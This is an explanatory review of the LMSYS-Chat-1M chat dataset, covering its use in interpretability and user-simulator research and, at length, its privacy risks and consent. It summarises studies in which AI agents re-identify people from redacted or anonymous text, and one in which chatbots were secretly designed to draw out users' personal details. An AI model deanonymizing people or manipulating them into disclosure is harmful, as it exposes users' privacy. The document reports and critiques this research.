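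The standard training method can make a concept look specific to the chat model when the base model also has it, because the method penalizes long vectors and can shrink the base model's vector for that concept to zero. This method found 3,176 "chat-only" latents, of which 2,132 (67%) failed a check for whether they were really specific to the chat model. A method that limits how many latents can be active found 134, and only one failed. The genuine ones included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

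The researchers tested whether these latents affect what the model writes by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Their main test used 512 conversations with prompts from another dataset and answers from Gemma. They repeated it on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same trends, although other chatbots had written the answers in that dataset and Gemma would not normally produce them.

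Google fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 on LMSYS prompts, probably including some that the crosscoder used. The base and chat versions might differ more on these prompts than on new ones. The main test makes it unlikely that this explains the whole result.

Developers often test AI agents on users simulated by an LLM. These simulators tend to be too cooperative and keep going where a real person would give up. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a user role vector, the difference between "user" and "assistant" in a model's activations, in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*.

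The team first checked that each LMSYS conversation had between 2 and 50 messages, valid role labels and no empty messages. Of the million conversations, 982,581 passed, which shows that the files are in good order, but the check didn't measure the quality of the conversations. The team then drew 100,000 at random, had GPT 5 Mini sort them into 24 types, and took 30 of each type, or 720 in total. GPT 5 Mini classified 13.0% of conversations as programming, almost the same as the 13.2% in *How2Everything*.

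A model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B, then reflected on each conversation twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The user role vector is the activations at the first token of the user reflection minus those at the first token of the assistant reflection, averaged over conversations. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, the effects of its topic and wording should largely cancel out.

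Adding the vector made the model's requests shorter and more casual. At one layer, an LLM judge's score for how much the requests resembled a real user's messages rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. The effect on whole conversations was much weaker. In a math-tutoring test, similarity to real students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. At the strongest setting, the simulated student expressed doubt in 57.2% of messages, while real students did so in 33.7%.

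One likely reason is that the vector is based on how Qwen portrays a user. Real people wrote the prompts in the conversations, but Qwen generated the reflections, and the published example of a "user" reflection is as polished as an assistant's reply.

### Where the age of the data matters

Many of the requests have not aged much. In one conversation that Jeong and colleagues used, the user asks for a message to congratulate a graduate, which someone could still ask for today. The answers become outdated faster, but most of these projects either replace them or have little need for good ones. In the persona vector test, bad answers were useful because the researchers wanted to find examples that teach bad habits.

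*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 14,727 prompts about security and privacy in WildChat but likewise did not use the original answers, because outdated models had written them. Instead, five LLMs answered 270 of the questions ten times each.

The dataset's age matters more when a developer wants a model to handle what people ask now. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) started its synthetic conversations with prompts from WildChat, which by then ran to August 2025, two years after LMSYS-Chat-1M ends. The report kept at most three identical prompts per cluster so that templates would not dominate. LMSYS-Chat-1M's 2023 chats are also of little help for training agents. NVIDIA used them only for general chat in Nemotron 3 Nano and built separate training data for software engineering and tool use.

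The dataset's age is also a problem for models that imitate users directly. USP-8b, a user simulator trained on 94,874 LMSYS conversations, imitates people who were trying out the chatbots of 2023. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used WildChat for a newer pair of simulators. It identified individual users by their hashed IP addresses and countries when dividing the data into training and test sets. The same split isn't possible with LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no user identifiers.

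## Were the users protected, and did they agree to this?

LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, which makes research harder but gives users some protection, because nobody can simply look up everything one person typed. LMSYS also removed some personal details before the release, but this protection is harder to judge because LMSYS didn't report how many it missed. Users accepted terms that allowed the release, but that is weak evidence that they knew about it.

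### What LMSYS removed

Zheng and colleagues write that they made their "best efforts" to remove conversations containing personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. In describing the collection, they don't say which tool they used, how many conversations they removed or how often the process failed.

LMSYS seems to have edited many conversations as well as dropping some. Name placeholders appear in 28.2% of the released conversations, and Zeng and colleagues describe a PII-redaction flag on each one, though the dataset paper does not list such a flag among the contents of a record.

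The 28.2% figure measures only how often the redaction program changed something, not how many names it missed or how many of the words it replaced were not real people's names. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the released conversations and count the personal details still in them.

### Why removing names may not be enough

Three studies give an idea of what redaction can miss, but none of them tested LMSYS-Chat-1M.

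*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, whose creators had already masked personal details with a Microsoft tool called Presidio. The researchers ran another Microsoft detector on 5,000 English conversations, each from a different IP address. It found personally identifiable information (PII) in over 70% of the users' queries. GPT-4 also labelled almost 15% as mentioning a sensitive topic that doesn't count as PII, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

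The 70% overstates how many people WildChat exposed. The detector counted the names of organizations, sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses, and picked up many names from stories, which may belong to invented characters. People also lie to chatbots, as *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) found by comparing what participants typed with what they had told a recruitment site.

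But when Mireshghallah and colleagues checked the rarer categories by hand, including email and street addresses, they found that nearly all the labels were correct and that many of the details belonged to real people. The items included a passport number.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, lists LMSYS-Chat-1M among the datasets in which users have shared things like passport numbers. It cites *Trust No Bot* as evidence, but that study covered only WildChat and ShareGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M may well have the same problem, since it also came from a free chatbot site with no registration. How serious the problem is depends on how much the redaction removed, which neither study measured.

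A text without personal details can still reveal its author through style and subject matter. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could recognize a customer who had switched to an anonymous service.

Researchers used 172,509 WildChat conversations from about 25,000 users, whom they told apart by hashed IP address and browser details. They treated the older conversations as a company's records and hid who wrote the most recent quarter. They then used an embedding model to match each anonymous conversation to the most similar one in the records.

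The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the users in the records. At that setting, it also wrongly linked at least one conversation for 10% of the users who were not in the records. Random guessing correctly linked 1% at most. If 2,000 people used the anonymous service and the company had records on half of them, the attack would correctly link about 100 of those 1,000 and wrongly link about 100 of the others, so a match is only a lead. The attack also only connects a text to other texts by the same author, so the company learns a name only if it already knows who wrote the earlier ones.

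Rewriting the prompts hardly helped, even when the researchers replaced identifying details with placeholders and removed quirks such as emoji and unusual capitals. The attack only has to succeed once per user, so a defense has to disguise all of that person's conversations.

LMSYS-Chat-1M would be harder to use this way, because without user identifiers it can't supply the records. An attacker would need other texts by known people. Pham and colleagues also tried grouping anonymous conversations by author, which doesn't require anyone's history. They scored the groups with a version of F1, based on how many conversations in a group share an author and how many of an author's conversations end up together. The best methods scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. The same method could probably recover part of the missing user information in LMSYS-Chat-1M,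 with many mistakes.

An AI agent that can search the web may be able to identify a user by name from a conversation. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tested this kind of identification on 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work. They based each interview on public facts about a real person who had taken part in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, so they knew the right answers. They removed direct identifiers, then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could name the person. The best five succeeded on 47% to 48% of the interviews.

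To test redaction, Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the person, and masked names of people, places and organizations with Presidio. At least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. One model, Kimi K3, scored 85.3% by itself, so either the others identified no one it had missed or the combined figure should be higher. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left details such as a job description, a project and its dates, which together were often enough to identify the person.

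The 85.3% comes from interviews that were already identifiable, about people with a public presence online, so it is not an estimate for ordinary chats. Wen and Li, who chose the interviews, warn against applying their results to the general population. Each interview also contains about 800 words of someone talking about their own work, while prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are far shorter on average.

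They found a much lower rate in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, with 43 verified matches (3.4%), although nobody outside Anthropic could confirm them. The rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M is probably lower still, since most people don't describe their careers when they try out a chatbot. But the dataset has a million conversations, so even a rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 identifiable conversations. Those most likely to be identifiable are the ones where someone pasted in a CV or cover letter to improve.

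### What users agreed to

Zheng and colleagues treat acceptance of the site's terms of use as consent. But the main text of their paper doesn't quote the terms or name a license, so it doesn't show how prominently the terms mentioned publication, or whether they mentioned companies training commercial models on the prompts.

WildChat's users got a clearer warning than LMSYS-Chat-1M's. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a consent screen that explained what the service would collect, including technical details about the user's device. The screen listed research and product development as possible uses and warned that the researchers might publish the data or share it with third parties. A second message asked users to confirm the statement "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The chatbot opened only after they clicked "OK".

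The second message makes WildChat's evidence of consent much better. People can click through it without thinking, but they don't have to find the notice of publication in the middle of a long document. Lawyers at AI2, the research institute behind WildChat, also review each release, and the paper names the license, which is one of AI2's own.

WildChat reveals more about its users than LMSYS-Chat-1M does, since it includes browser details, hashed IP addresses and rough locations. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual, but they acknowledge that researchers could link conversations by the same user. Their first claim is too strong, given the passport number and the addresses that Mireshghallah and colleagues found.

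### The arguments over release

Zheng and colleagues' main argument for release is that companies keep their logs private, so outsiders otherwise can't study how people use chatbots. LMSYS wanted to collect the same kind of data openly. Its users also got a free service and were notified through the terms.

The comparison with companies is fair. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. People who used a commercial chatbot instead of the LMSYS site might still have had their prompts used for training, but their conversations would not have been published for anyone to search.

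Publication can also help protect users. Because WildChat was public, Mireshghallah and colleagues were able to find personal details in it and warn its maintainers. Outsiders can't check a company's private logs in this way.

Most of the objections come from people writing about chat data in general. King and colleagues criticize treating a posted policy as consent. People rarely read privacy policies, which are long and hard to understand, and each user is left to investigate them. The LMSYS terms may have been shorter than a company's policies, but people who wanted to try a new chatbot had little reason to study them.

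Users also can't consent for other people. Zhan and colleagues point out that users may reveal details about friends or relatives without their knowledge. WildChat has examples from work and study too, including a professor's request for a recommendation letter. The request, which Mireshghallah and colleagues quote with the names changed, gives the student's university, courses and a score. The professor presumably clicked through WildChat's two consent steps, but the student did not.

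Later uses of the data raise a similar problem. Under the data-protection principle of purpose limitation, an organization should use data only for the purpose it collected them for. King and colleagues apply this principle to companies, but it is also relevant here, because people who visited the LMSYS site to compare chatbots may not have expected Google to train Gemma 2 on their prompts. Zheng and colleagues did suggest training as a use, but their paper came out after the users had typed the prompts.

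The risk of identification can also grow after people have agreed. Li (2026) argues in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that interviews with scientists become easier to trace as the scientists publish their papers and AI systems improve. Each of Li's attempts to identify an interviewee took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Users in 2023 could hardly have taken this increased risk into account.

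Withdrawing consent would be difficult too. The site had no accounts, so a former user has no easy way to prove that a conversation is theirs. Even if LMSYS deleted it, other people's copies and the models already trained on it would remain.

### Would clearer consent have been enough?

Tran and colleagues asked 300 US ChatGPT users about sharing chat data, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person also rated 30 imaginary cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The cases varied at random in who received the data and why, how much the user knew, and whether the data was anonymized and free of personal details.

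On a 100-point scale, people rated sharing 4.2 points less appropriate when users weren't informed than when they were asked for consent in advance. People rated it about the same whether users were informed or asked. The rating fell by 2.0 points if personal details remained and by 1.4 points if the data wasn't anonymized. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a university researcher or a hospital, or whether the purpose was a public research dataset or a better AI product.

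These results partly support LMSYS, since its terms did inform users. But survey respondents were told outright that they had been informed, while a user who clicked past the terms without reading them was in practice closer to uninformed.

Consent also made only a small difference. The survey's estimates give a case close to LMSYS-Chat-1M a score of about 42 out of 100, which is on the disapproving side of the scale. In that case, a university computer scientist creates a public dataset, users know about it, and the conversations are anonymous and free of personal details. However, respondents were thinking of their own ChatGPT conversations, and the hobbyists and researchers who made up most of the LMSYS site's visitors might have minded less.

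A dispute over Anthropic's interviews was about what consent covers when redaction fails. Li looked at 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and used an AI agent to find the publications mentioned in six of them. Some were theses, which have a single author, so they identified the interviewee. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again.

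Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li responds that participants may reasonably have expected anonymity. The script for one group of interviews, for example, included an assurance that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

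LMSYS would have more trouble making Anthropic's argument, because Zheng and colleagues presented PII removal as a safeguard, saying they did it "to ensure the safe release of data". If the removal failed for some users, LMSYS could not fully answer the complaint by pointing to the terms.

Zhan and colleagues faced a similar choice and kept their study's dialogues private, though they published their chatbot instructions and analysis materials. They had 502 people talk to chatbots, some of which they had secretly designed to draw out personal information. Participants had agreed that their dialogues might be shared after anonymization, and they could withdraw their data at the end if they changed their minds. When the researchers tried to anonymize the dialogues, they could easily replace an address but not a distinctive life story. Their invented example is someone who finished a PhD in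 2015, became an assistant professor in 2018, launched a popular online course in 2020 and joined a company in 2023. A LinkedIn search might be enough to find that person.

The researchers' dialogues were riskier than most of LMSYS-Chat-1M because several of the chatbots kept asking for personal details, but there were only about 500 to check. If careful researchers could not make those safe to publish, an automatic program is unlikely to have made a million conversations safe.

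Wen and Li have not released their synthetic interviews, but they are designing a hosted service through which other researchers could run tests under controlled access. A similar service could work for future collections of real chats, at least for studies that only need to count or classify them. It would come too late for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which researchers and companies have been copying since 2023.
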